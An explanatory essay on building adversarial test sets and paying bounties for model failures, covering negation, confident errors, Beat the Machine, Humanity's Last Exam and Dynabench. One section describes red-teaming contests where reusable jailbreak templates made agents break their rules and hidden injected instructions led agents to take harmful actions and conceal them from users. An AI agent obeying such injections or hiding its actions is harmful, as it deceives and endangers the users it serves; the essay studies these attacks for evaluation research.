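# Paying for model failures and building challenge sets for negation, compositionality, tool use and safety

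## What a general test set can miss

Researchers and developers usually evaluate machine learning models on a general test set, which is a broad sample of a task's inputs, such as a thousand questions about short newspaper passages. An answer key lists the answer that the set's makers recorded as correct for each item, and the model gets a single score, the share of items on which its output agrees with the key. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish the task, the skill that a tester wants a model to show, from the benchmark, the data and metric that stand in for that skill. Nobody can prove in general that the benchmark measures the task.

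If the items in a general test set resemble the inputs a model will receive in use, the average score is a fair guide to the model's average performance, but a poor guide to its performance on any kind of input that is rare in the set. Researchers look for such weaknesses in two ways. They pay people for inputs on which a current top model fails, or they build a test set around a single source of difficulty, such as negation.

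### How an average dilutes a rare difficulty

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 test items contain a negation. A model gets 95% of the other 980 right, which makes 931, and half of the 20, which makes 10, so its score is 94.1%. If negation gave it no special trouble, it would score 95.0%, and if it failed all 20 items, it would score 93.1%. The sampling error of the overall score is about plus or minus 1.5 points, so a reader who sees only 94.1% cannot tell that anything is wrong.

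Scoring the 20 negation items separately gives only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy on negation. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p measured on N items is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N). With p = 0.5 and N = 20, that is plus or minus 22 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between 28% and 72%. The formula is also unreliable at this size. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at 100 items. If a model gets all 20 items right, the formula gives an interval of zero width. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. The Wilson interval runs from about 30% to 70% for 10 right out of 20, and from about 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20.

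Enlarging the general test set until it has enough negation items takes a lot of labeling. Estimating an accuracy near 50% to within 5 points takes about 385 negation items. If 2% of items contain negation, a tester would have to collect and label about 19,000 items to get them. The number needed grows as models improve, because every model gets more of the same items right. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect a gain from 80% to 81%, but that detecting a gain from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.

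The example is invented, but something very similar happened in benchmarks from a few years ago. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, counted negations in eight widely used data sets. In seven of them, between 0.8% and 16% of sentences contained a negation, compared with 23% to 30% in general English text. They then checked by hand whether each negation mattered, meaning that removing it would change the correct answer, and found that most did not. The table gives the scores of RoBERTa, a strong language model of the time, on four of the data sets. The last column, calculated from their percentages, gives the number of items used for the scores in the column before it.

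| Data set and task | Without negation | With negation | Where the negation matters | Items where it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does this text answer the question?) | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.67 | about 20 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.73 | about 26 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.86 | about 97 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.47 | about 101 |

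The scores are F1 values, a measure of accuracy that allows for unequal class sizes. On QQP the model did slightly better with negation than without, so a tester who made only that comparison would have concluded that negation was no problem. The weakness appears only after a further split, which leaves so few items on QNLI and QQP that the size of the drop there is quite uncertain. But scores drop in all four data sets, which is hard to explain by chance.

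Overall accuracy can hide failures other than those on negation. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a medical imaging model can have high overall accuracy and still consistently miss a rare, aggressive subtype of cancer. When nobody knows in advance which subgroup to check, a statistic can show that performance is uneven. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) sorts a benchmark's items into groups on which a model's predictions are similar. It weights each group by size, reduces the weight of groups whose accuracy is far from the overall mean, and takes the entropy of the weights, scaled from 0 to 1. A high value means that performance is even across the groups. The values varied considerably across 19 benchmarks and 36 models. Removing some overrepresented material changed accuracy substantially on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical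 questions, but very little on BoolQ, a general reading set. However, the method sorts items into at most 20 groups, and a property like negation, which can occur in any subject, may not form its own group.

Some failures are so rare that the test set contains no instance of them, so no way of splitting it will reveal them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may behave safely throughout a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Zero failures on 1,000 independent prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million requests.

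### Errors that come with high confidence

A rare weakness would do less harm if the model had low confidence whenever the weakness caused an error, because the system could then pass the case to a person. Confidence here means the probability that a classifier assigns to its output, or the figure that a chatbot gives when a user asks how sure it is. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) gives the example of a program that is unsure whether a photograph shows a cat, so a person has to check. Such cases are known unknowns. An unknown unknown is an error that the model makes with high confidence, so no one is asked to check it.

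*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) shows how a model can come to make confident errors. If the training pictures for a cat-and-dog classifier include only black dogs, white cats and brown cats, colour alone separates the two classes, so the classifier may learn colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label a white dog a cat with high confidence, and do the same with the next white dog. Errors that come from a gap in the training data tend to cluster like this, which makes them worth searching for, because a person who has found one mislabelled white dog has a good idea of what to try next.

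Current language models still have this problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on the easiest ones, which makes it harder to catch errors by looking for low confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by models from six laboratories, the models stated a confidence of roughly 80% or more for 120 of their 167 wrong answers (72%). That share is less reliable than it looks, for reasons discussed below.

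Negation is a more specific example. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models plain and negated versions of questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When GPT-5.6 Luna answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one about 52% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was about 40%. The researchers also measured confidence in six open models, which repeated their original answers more often when they had been more confident in them.

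Changing an input slightly and watching for instability may not expose a confident error. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) tracked the internal states of three open models on true-or-false factual questions. These states were not clearly more sensitive to small changes when the model was confidently wrong than when it was confidently right, which suggests that some of these errors may be stable.

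### Searching for failures and measuring a cause

If neither the average nor the model's confidence reveals a weakness, someone has to look for it. Adversarial collection means building a test set from items that a target model fails. The target model is the model that contributors try to make fail, or that the organisers use to filter out easy items. When a company invites the public to break its newest chatbot, that chatbot is the target model. A bounty is a payment for showing a failure that meets stated rules, for instance 50 dollars for each arithmetic problem that the chatbot gets wrong and two reviewers can solve. The idea is older than today's chatbots. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid online workers for web pages that a classifier got wrong. The reward can also be points, as in CATS4ML, an open contest that Aroyo and Paritosh describe. Participants searched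 a public image collection and scored points when human raters disagreed with the average verdict of several models.

Organisers can run a search without a theory of what will go wrong, but the failures it finds are hard to interpret. Contributors look where they expect to succeed, so the proportion of failures among their submissions depends on their skill as much as on the model, and it cannot serve as an error rate for ordinary use. Each failing input also has many properties. If a model fails on a long legal question with two negations and an unusual name, the cause may be any of those properties or something else.

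A challenge set is a test set built to separate such reasons by measuring the effect of one stressor, an identifiable property of an input that may cause failure. In "What is not the capital of Spain?" the stressor is the word "not". The control item is the same question without the stressor, "What is the capital of Spain?", and it tests whether the model can name the capital. Without the control, a wrong answer to the negated question could be due to missing knowledge of geography rather than the negation. Two items that differ only in the stressor form a minimal pair. Pairing also changes the statistics, as described in the section on building a challenge set.

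The name "challenge set" goes back at least to machine translation. In *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) wrote 108 short English sentences, each testing one point where French grammar differs from English. Three bilingual speakers answered one yes-or-no question about each translation, such as whether the verb agreed with its subject. The sentences cover many such points, with at least three for each, so the collection is a bundle of very small challenge sets. On an ordinary test set, a neural system led an older phrase-based system by 0.4 points of BLEU, a standard score for overlap with a reference translation. Most readers would have taken that for a tie, but on the challenge sentences the neural system led by 21 percentage points. Two phrase-based systems, by contrast, were 2.3 BLEU points apart on the ordinary set and one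 percentage point apart on the challenge sentences. Isabelle and his co-authors did not propose dropping the ordinary test set, which is still needed to predict how a system will perform on new text.

The two methods work best in sequence, since collected failures can suggest a cause, which a challenge set can then test. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) did both in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, though they drew their failures from an existing test set instead of paying for them. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They took 100 errors made by the best available model of its type and sorted them by apparent cause. Words such as "no" and "not" seemed to account for 13%, because the model tended to predict a contradiction wherever they occurred. The researchers could find no reason for 26%. To test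 their suspicion about negation, they added "and false is not true" to the second sentence of every item in the development set. The addition is always true, so every correct answer stays the same. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 39.5%, not far above the 33% that guessing would give.

### Three questions for any such set

Before treating any set of failures as evidence of a weakness, researchers need to establish whether the failures are real, whether the stressor caused them, and whether the result holds for other models.

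An apparent failure may come from a mistake in the answer key or by the judge, the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. For example, a program judges badly if it marks "the city of Madrid" wrong because the key has only "Madrid". In the audit of confident errors, a provisional review of the scoring reduced the number of wrong answers, and the share of high-confidence errors among them fell from 72% to about 50%. Confident errors remained, but the percentage depends on the scoring, so any report of it needs to name the scoring used. Collecting only failures increases the proportion of items with faulty keys, because a capable model's correct answers are marked wrong wherever the key is wrong. If 20 of 1,000 candidate items have faulty keys, and a model answers those 20 correctly but errs on 5% of the rest, the collector keeps 69 apparent failures, 29%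 of which are faults in the key.

In the experiment by Naik and colleagues, negation can account for at most about 8 of the 34.7 points by which the model's accuracy fell. The altered items contain "not", but they also end in an odd, irrelevant clause. The researchers had built another version, for a different purpose, that ended in "and true is true", which contains no negation. The same model scored 47.2% on that version, a drop of about 27 points from the original items. This makes the version with the harmless clause a better control than the originals. Compared with it, negation did hurt this model, but much less than the headline comparison suggests.

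A large number of failures by one model does not show that other models share its weaknesses. Bowman and Dahl observe that anyone can build a benchmark entirely from an imperfect model's errors. Suppose that models A and B each answer 90% of a task's inputs correctly and that their errors are unrelated. On a set of A's failures, A scores zero and B scores about 90%, although neither is better at the task. A developer could therefore top the ranking with a model that makes as many mistakes as the target model, but different ones. Such a set may also omit whole skills that the task requires because the target model already handled them correctly. The usual safeguard is to test a held-out model, one that played no part in collecting or filtering the items. If contributors gathered the items against one company's chatbot, for example, a rival's chatbot could serve as the held-out model. Failures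 that recur in the held-out model are better evidence of a shared weakness than any number of failures by the target model.

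## How the payment rule decides which failures people look for

A bounty needs a rule for what counts as a failure and how much each one pays. Contributors then look for whichever failures earn them the most money for their time. Attenberg and colleagues saw this in 2011 with Beat the Machine, which paid people to find web pages that a classifier got wrong. They redesigned the task three times, and their paper describes what had gone wrong before each change.

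### The cost of checking pages at random

Their example is a firm that keeps advertisements away from hate speech. A classifier scores each web page, and the firm wants to know which hateful pages the classifier misses. Customers report missed credit card fraud, but a firm may never learn that its classifier passed a hateful page as harmless.

The firm could pay people to read pages at random. Suppose 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech, which is more than the true share, and the classifier errs on 5% of both hateful and harmless pages. (The paper's "95% error rate" is a slip for 95% accuracy.) Of 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech, and the classifier misses one. Someone would have to read all 20,000 to find it, and would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged.

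Checkers usually save effort by reading the pages on which the classifier had low confidence. They find more errors per page that way, but they miss the "unknown unknowns", the errors the classifier makes with high confidence. Attenberg and colleagues warn that with a capable classifier, checkers may have to read millions of high-confidence pages to find a single error.

### Four versions of one bounty

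In the original version, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, submitted the addresses of web pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every five addresses and a fixed bonus of at most 50 cents for each error. To make cheating harder, the organisers hired trusted people from outside Mechanical Turk to judge whether the classifier was really wrong. Judging took between a few minutes and a few hours, so workers could not tell whether they were doing well and had little chance to learn from their results.

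The organisers then showed workers the classifier's verdict at once. A worker who disagreed with it could submit the page and receive provisional points, which turned into cash when a judge confirmed the error. Workers used this quick feedback to look for the errors that were easiest to get paid for. The bonus was the same for harmless pages that the classifier had flagged and hateful pages that it had missed, but the harmless pages were much easier to find. In the example above, they are about 1,000 times as common. As a result, the firm received mostly false alarms, although it wanted the missed hateful pages.

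Some workers cheated by submitting random addresses and always insisting that the classifier was wrong. At these rates, even a few mistakes by the judges would make this profitable. If judges wrongly confirmed 2 in 100 such claims, at 50 cents each, the worker would earn an average of 1 cent per address, five times the base pay.

The next redesign split the work into two tasks, one for finding offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless and one for finding harmless pages that it had flagged. Workers found the instructions easier to follow, and the system could reject many useless submissions without a judge. If the task was to find missed hate speech, the system could reject any page that the classifier clearly labeled as hate speech.

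The bonus was still the same for borderline and confident errors. In the final version, the bonus rose in proportion to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. An error at close to 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and an error at 75% earned less. Workers also got a small bonus when the classifier was right but unsure, such as when it gave a hateful page a 60% chance of being hateful.

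The bonus rises fairly slowly with the model's confidence. If it was strictly proportional, an error at 51% confidence paid about 26 cents, so a worker who could find borderline errors more than twice as fast as confident ones would have earned more by looking for borderline ones. An organiser who cares mainly about confident errors would need a steeper scale or a minimum confidence for payment.

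### What the workers found

Attenberg and colleagues tested the final version on two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. For comparison, they divided the confidence scale into equal bands, drew the same number of pages from each band and had people check them. This method, called stratified sampling, finds more errors than a plain random sample because it includes more low-confidence pages.

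| Classifier | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |

The sample column counts every page drawn, while the submissions column counts only the pages that workers chose to submit after seeing the classifier's verdict. The figures therefore show how much of the judges' time the bounty saved, but not the time workers spent on pages they discarded. Nearly three quarters of the submissions were not errors, even though workers could see the verdict first.

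The severity of the errors is better evidence for the method. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had rated an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the stratified sample were near misses. But the experiment had no group of workers on a flat bonus, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the sliding scale. People who search the open web for a classifier's mistakes might find more high-confidence errors than a sample does, however they are paid.

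The researchers also checked whether the errors the workers found were just isolated oddities. They trained a new classifier on those errors alone to tell missed pages from false alarms. It did well on errors it had not seen in training, which would be unlikely if the errors had nothing in common. A classifier trained on errors from the stratified sample did less well, and neither worked well on the other's errors. The bounty and the sample had turned up different kinds of mistakes, so a firm would have reason to use both.

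Organisers can also steer a search by giving instructions. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) derived simple rules that approximated a classifier's confident predictions, for example that a film review containing "best" and not "bad" is positive. They then gave workers a review that fitted the rule and asked them to make it negative while keeping it within the rule. Compared with an automatic search of existing texts, the method scored between 32% and 69% higher on a measure that credits each unknown unknown and subtracts the cost of the work. On two of the three data sets, workers did much better with the rules than without them. On the third, the film reviews, the rules described the classifier poorly and did not bring that improvement. The researchers had removed part of the training data to create blind spots, so the gains may be smaller for a classifier without deliberately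 created ones.

### What four later contests paid for

Later contests on language models had much larger budgets than Beat the Machine. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 offered money for whole data sets on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, with a pool of $250,000 according to *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize*. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI offered $500,000 for questions to use in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge.

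Gray Swan AI, which runs a public platform for attacking AI systems, held the other two contests. Both targeted AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a shop's ordering system. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, in which participants tried to make agents break their own rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in which participants hid instructions in material that an agent would read.

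| Contest | What participants had to produce | Prize money | Behaviour the rule rewards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Scaling Prize | A data set that shows a strong and important effect | One prize of $100,000, five of $20,000, ten of $5,000 | Severity and novelty | Errors in the key can create the effect |
| Humanity's Last Exam | A question that leading models fail | $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500 | Novelty and quality; the author order adds a reward for volume | Errors in the key help a question to qualify |
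| Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Many successful attacks, fast ones, or the first on a target | $171,800 in total | Volume and speed; first-break prizes reward new targets | Near-copies |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | An attack that causes a harmful action and conceals it | $40,000 in total | Severity, through the definition of success | Near-copies and lucky successes |

### Paying for severity and novelty

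When a contest pays for a whole data set, entrants earn nothing extra by copying an item, because a thousand versions of one trick count as a single entry. The Inverse Scaling Prize recommended about 1,000 items per data set, with a minimum of 300, so that the effect would be clear. Reviewers considered how strong, important and surprising the effect was, whether the items covered the task fully, and whether someone else could reproduce the effect from the description. Effects documented in earlier work were not eligible.

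The standard for the larger prizes was so high that nobody won one. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest received 99 entries over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each, one more than planned, for a total of $55,000. Many entries showed the effect convincingly but did not show well enough that the failure would matter in the real world. The contest offered $100,000 for a severe failure, but in four months no entry met the reviewers' standard for that prize. It is hard to say whether such failures were rare or whether entrants lacked the time and means to demonstrate them.

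Humanity's Last Exam ranked single questions instead. CAIS's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* told contributors that prizes might depend on a question's quality or on its novelty compared with the others. A place in the top 50 was worth ten times as much as a place in the next 500, so contributors had good reason to spend a long time on one excellent question. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the resulting paper, and people with more accepted questions would be listed higher. With 550 prizes and about 3,000 questions in the first public release, most accepted questions earned no money, so many contributors were probably motivated mainly by authorship, which rewarded getting many questions accepted.

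### Paying for errors in the key

Both contests favored questions with wrong answer keys, even if nobody intended to cheat. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a question qualified for review only if leading models failed it. A wrong key could therefore let an easy question through, and the contributor would see the same result as for a hard one. Reviewers then had to notice the mistake, on questions that only a few specialists could answer.

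In the Inverse Scaling Prize, an incorrect answer key could itself produce inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues note that simple true-or-false questions with swapped labels would almost certainly qualify, because better models would agree with the false labels less often. The organisers therefore paid contractors to answer at least 50 items from each winning task, and the contractors agreed with the submitted answers on 98% to 100% of those items.

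Entrants could also fool themselves by choosing items that happened to trip up the public GPT-3 models they tested on. To catch this, the organisers ran the entries on held-out private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Two of the contest's four scoring methods also had a loophole. They compared a model's answers to two versions of a prompt, and adding irrelevant text to one version could produce the effect even if the model had no real weakness. The organisers advised entrants to avoid these two methods or include control experiments, and no winning entry used either method.

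After the first release of Humanity's Last Exam, its organisers, Scale AI and CAIS, offered a bounty for serious errors in the questions and answers, which their earlier rule had encouraged. The bounty ran until March 21, 2025. Typos earned nothing, and if several people reported the same error, the earliest report had priority. This priority rule removes the reward for copying someone else's report, but it favours quick reports over careful ones. A bounty on errors also gives people a reason to allege errors that are not there, much as some Beat the Machine workers did with random pages. The organisers alone decided what counted, and they paid only after validating a report.

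### Paying for volume

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge rewarded the total number of successful attacks, as well as speed and first successes. When totals are rewarded, someone who has found a wording that works on one agent can usually get the next success most easily by reusing it with a different request. Zou and colleagues found many families of attacks that reused wording in this way. One template with a blank for the request worked in 58% of the scenarios they tried on one model.

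First-break prizes instead encourage people to move on to new targets, because each target can have only one first success. The organisers also introduced new scenarios every week, so there were always more unbroken targets to try. The paper does not report how participants divided their time between repeating old attacks and trying new targets.

An automated judge gave quick verdicts in this contest, and participants could appeal to human experts. Participants had reason to contest wrongly rejected attacks but no reason to report wrongly accepted ones, so appeals corrected only the first kind of mistake, and the total after appeals is likely too high. When the organisers built a test set from the results, they first filtered the attacks with a stricter automated judge. They also kept at most five attacks for each pair of scenario and model, which limited the influence of templates that produced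 many successful attacks. Only 4,700 of more than 62,000 successful attacks remained. With 44 scenarios and 22 models, the cap alone allowed no more than 4,840, so being left out doesn't show that an attack was bad.

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had a stricter test for success, requiring the agent to carry out the harmful action and give no sign of it in its reply to the user. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked, read the agent's responses and request a verdict only when one looked promising. This makes unreliable attacks worth submitting, because a model can respond differently to the same input each time. An attack that works on 2% of tries has a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 tries. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, many failed. An organiser who wants reliable attacks could rerun each one several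 times and pay according to the share of runs that succeed.

### How varied the failures were

A small number of skilled people among the Arena's 464 participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the results. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one changed character still counted as new. Dziemian and colleagues later looked for near-copies that had worked in at least three scenarios and found five groups. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Three other groups also had a single author each, and the fifth had nine.

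The five groups contain only 117 of the 8,648 successful attacks, but the search ignored repetition within one or two scenarios, so it understates the amount of copying. For several models, successes also began to accumulate faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and the researchers suggest that participants had found an effective approach and were reusing it.

We would expect all this if people can profit from reusing a good attack, but it does not isolate the effect of money. People also repeat what works when they compete for rank or are curious. Comparing the two Gray Swan contests does not help much, because they used different models, scenarios and definitions of success. They also offered almost the same prize money per participant, about $86, so the comparison reveals little about the effect of larger prizes. A direct test would randomly assign contributors to different payment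 rules, give them the same target model and count the distinct failures each group found.

Organisers can influence where people search without changing the prizes. In the Arena, each participant saw the models under random anonymous names, with an effectively random model selected by default. Most of the 13 models drew attacks from 130 to 160 people each.

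## Collecting failures against a working model

The workers in Beat the Machine looked for web pages that already existed. In many later projects, contributors write the inputs themselves. A contributor writes an item and records the correct answer, and the target model answers at once. If the two answers differ, other people check the contributor's answer, and the organisers keep the item if they confirm it. When the organisers have enough items, they train a stronger model, partly on those items, and make it the next target.

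### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran this loop three times in *Adversarial NLI*, using natural language inference (NLI), the task that Naik and colleagues also used. Each worker on Mechanical Turk received a short passage and one of the task's three labels (follows, contradicts or neither), and had to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would label differently. After each try, the worker saw the model's probability for each label. Workers had up to five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds, and earned a bonus for each error that other people confirmed.

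One passage described melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand fighting, in contrast to ranged weapons. For the label "contradiction", a worker wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model classified this statement as following from the passage. Of the first two people who checked the item, one agreed with the worker and the other chose "neither", so a third person broke the tie in the worker's favour. Checkers who agreed with each other but not with the worker could overrule the worker's label. The organisers threw out items on which nobody agreed.

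The test set contains only confirmed errors. The training set also includes items that the model got right, which nobody checked.

| Round | Target model | Source of passages | Items | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | about 19,000 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia | about 47,000 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa with more training data | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and other texts | about 103,000 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

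Both percentages are shares of all items in the round. An apparent error is an item on which the model disagreed with the writer. BERT was an older and weaker language model than RoBERTa. In rounds 2 and 3, the organisers trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each try, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy.

The rate of confirmed errors rose slightly in round 3, but the passages had also changed. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell again, to 6.9%. The target models were probably getting harder to fool, although this comparison assumes that the workers were equally skilled in every round.

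The error count depends heavily on checking. The checkers did not confirm 38% of the apparent errors in round 1 and just over half in rounds 2 and 3. We expect this share to grow as the target model improves, because the model makes fewer real errors while the writers keep making mistakes at about the same rate.

Nie and colleagues also had a linguist sort 500 confirmed errors from each round by the kind of reasoning they required. In round 1, 38% of the errors involved numbers or dates, but in round 3 only 10% did, according to the paper's table (the text gives 17%). The model may have learned from the earlier errors, so workers had to try something else. But Wikipedia articles usually begin with dates, and round 3 drew many of its passages from other sources, so workers also had fewer dates to write about.

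### Dynabench and the rate of fooling the model

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the loop into a public web platform with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Contributors could see which words had most influenced the model's output and explain why they thought it had failed.

The organisers varied the procedure by task. For sentiment analysis, they asked some workers to write sentences from scratch and others to edit a sentence from a real review. The edited sentences were more varied. For hate speech, they hired and trained analysts. After the first round, the analysts also wrote a second version of about half of the entries, with a small change that reversed the correct label. For natural language inference, the organisers followed the three rounds of Adversarial NLI with a fourth, in which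 workers faced two models of different designs. They hoped this would make the new items depend less on the weaknesses of one design.

Human-confirmed errors made up 33% of the items for natural language inference, 34% for question answering, 35% for sentiment analysis and 44% for hate speech. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing these rates across tasks, because the target models and interfaces differed.

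Even the figures for a single task can be hard to compare. Adversarial NLI had a confirmed error rate of 9.5% over about 169,000 items. Dynabench includes Adversarial NLI's three rounds and only about 1,000 more items, yet its rate is 33%. Even if the target models had failed on every added item, the rate would have risen only to about 10%. The two papers must have counted differently, and Kiela and colleagues do not explain how. A rate of fooling the model means little unless we know whether it is a share of all attempts, all finished tasks or all items that the organisers kept.

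Collecting items this way costs more than ordinary data collection. Kiela and colleagues put the average cost of writing and checking an item at about $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two earlier data sets on the same task. The cost is likely to rise as models improve, because more attempts to fool them fail. In Adversarial NLI, the median time per confirmed error rose from about two minutes in round 1 to three minutes in round 2.

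Another risk of repeated rounds is that writers will concentrate on the newest weakness. A later model may then lose an ability that an earlier one had, and the latest round may not reveal the loss. Kiela and colleagues therefore recommend testing on all the rounds, along with any good fixed test set.

Kiela and colleagues' four tasks all had answers that were fairly easy to mark right or wrong. For free text, where it is harder to tell whether a contributor has fooled the model, they suggest asking the contributor whether the output is good enough. *Dynatask* (2022) later extended the platform so that people could set up benchmarks for other tasks and choose their own metrics.

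### How a question got into Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam used only questions with short, definite answers that a program can check. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium published the latest version of the exam's paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in *Nature* in January 2026. Contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, submitted each question with its answer and a detailed solution. The platform then tested the question on several target models.

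The organisers tested questions with images against GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and added o1-mini and o1-preview for text-only questions. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question, which had at least five options, could still qualify if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed.

Allowing one correct answer keeps many questions that would otherwise be rejected because of a lucky guess. Suppose six models know nothing about a five-option question and guess independently. The chance that at least one guesses correctly is 74%, so a rule that all six must fail would reject most such questions. Allowing one correct answer lowers the chance of rejection to 34%.

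The paper's methods section states the rule this way, but the main text says the models must do worse on average than random guessing. With six models and five options, the two versions agree, since one correct answer in six is 17% and guessing would give 20%. With four models, one correct answer is 25%, so a question with an image could pass under one version and fail under the other.

Questions that passed went to reviewers with a graduate degree in the field. In the first round, one to three reviewers scored each question against a rubric and suggested how to make it more precise. In the second round, the organisers and reviewers they had trained chose from the questions that had scored well in the first.

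| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Attempts to get a question past the models | more than 70,000 |
| Questions that passed the model check | about 13,000 |
| Candidates after the first round of review | about 6,000 |
| Questions in the public set | 2,500 |

In the first step, one question could account for several attempts, because contributors could change a question and try again, for example by adding answer options when a model had reached the right answer by bad reasoning. The step therefore does not show that the models could answer four fifths of the questions. In the last step, the organisers kept some questions for a private test set and removed others after the first release, so this is not a simple rejection rate. For example, they looked for questions that models got right only with web search, and deleted those whose answers were easy to find online.

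The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam expected expert reviewers to judge whether each question met the guidelines, but not to verify every solution in full. In Adversarial NLI, by contrast, several people checked the label of each apparent error, and they rejected around half of the apparent errors in the later rounds. Humanity's Last Exam relied more on its contributors for correct answers, and its organisers audited samples of the questions, as described in the next section.

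A model that fails a question once may answer it correctly on another attempt. When the organisers ran some of the target models on the finished set, GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right and o1 got 8.0%. They attribute these correct answers to random variation in the models' answers and lucky guesses, and they advise against treating small changes near zero as progress.

The original collection also had no later round that targeted a stronger model. The organisers have announced HLE-Rolling, a version to which they will regularly add new questions. This would bring the project closer to Dynabench.

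### Filtering questions that already exist

Organisers can take a large pool of existing questions and delete those that models answer correctly, instead of asking people to write against a model. In *KMMMU*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) started with about 68,000 questions with images from Korean civil service tests, technical qualifications and academic olympiads. They ran four models in turn, removing the questions each one answered correctly: Phi-3.5-Vision-Instruct, InternVL-3.5-38B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This left 3,466 questions, about 5% of the pool.

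Lee and colleagues used the filter only to choose difficult questions and checked validity separately. The questions and answer keys came from the examinations, so the question writers had no reason to want a model to fail. Before the filtering, five native Korean speakers compared the digitised questions with the originals, including the images, formulas and answer keys.

Filtering still raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, as any collection of failures does. If 0.5% of the 68,000 questions had a wrong key, and the models' answers never matched one, all 340 would pass the filter and make up about 10% of the final set.

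A strict filter also favors questions that require a written answer over multiple-choice ones. If four models independently guess at random on a multiple-choice question with four options, there is only a 32% chance that they all get it wrong and the question survives. An equally hard question that requires a written answer would almost always survive. Other benchmarks have used looser rules. Lee and colleagues report that MMLU-Pro, a set of text-only exam questions, excluded a question only if more than four of eight models got it right.

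Lee and colleagues compared numerical representations of the question texts before and after filtering to see whether the filter had changed the mix of questions. The overall distribution stayed similar, which suggests the set still covers much the same subjects. The comparison does not show whether the remaining questions are hard for the same reasons as those in the original pool. The researchers say the set is not a random sample of Korean exam questions.

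The choice between writing new questions and filtering existing ones depends partly on what organisers want to find. A writer who sees the model fail can follow up with a similar item, and can invent a kind of question that no examiner has thought of. Filtering can find only the weaknesses that existing questions expose. But people wrote those questions to test other people, so a filtered set is less likely to contain strange wording devised to trick a model. Filtering is also easy to repeat with newer models, as long as the pool is large enough.

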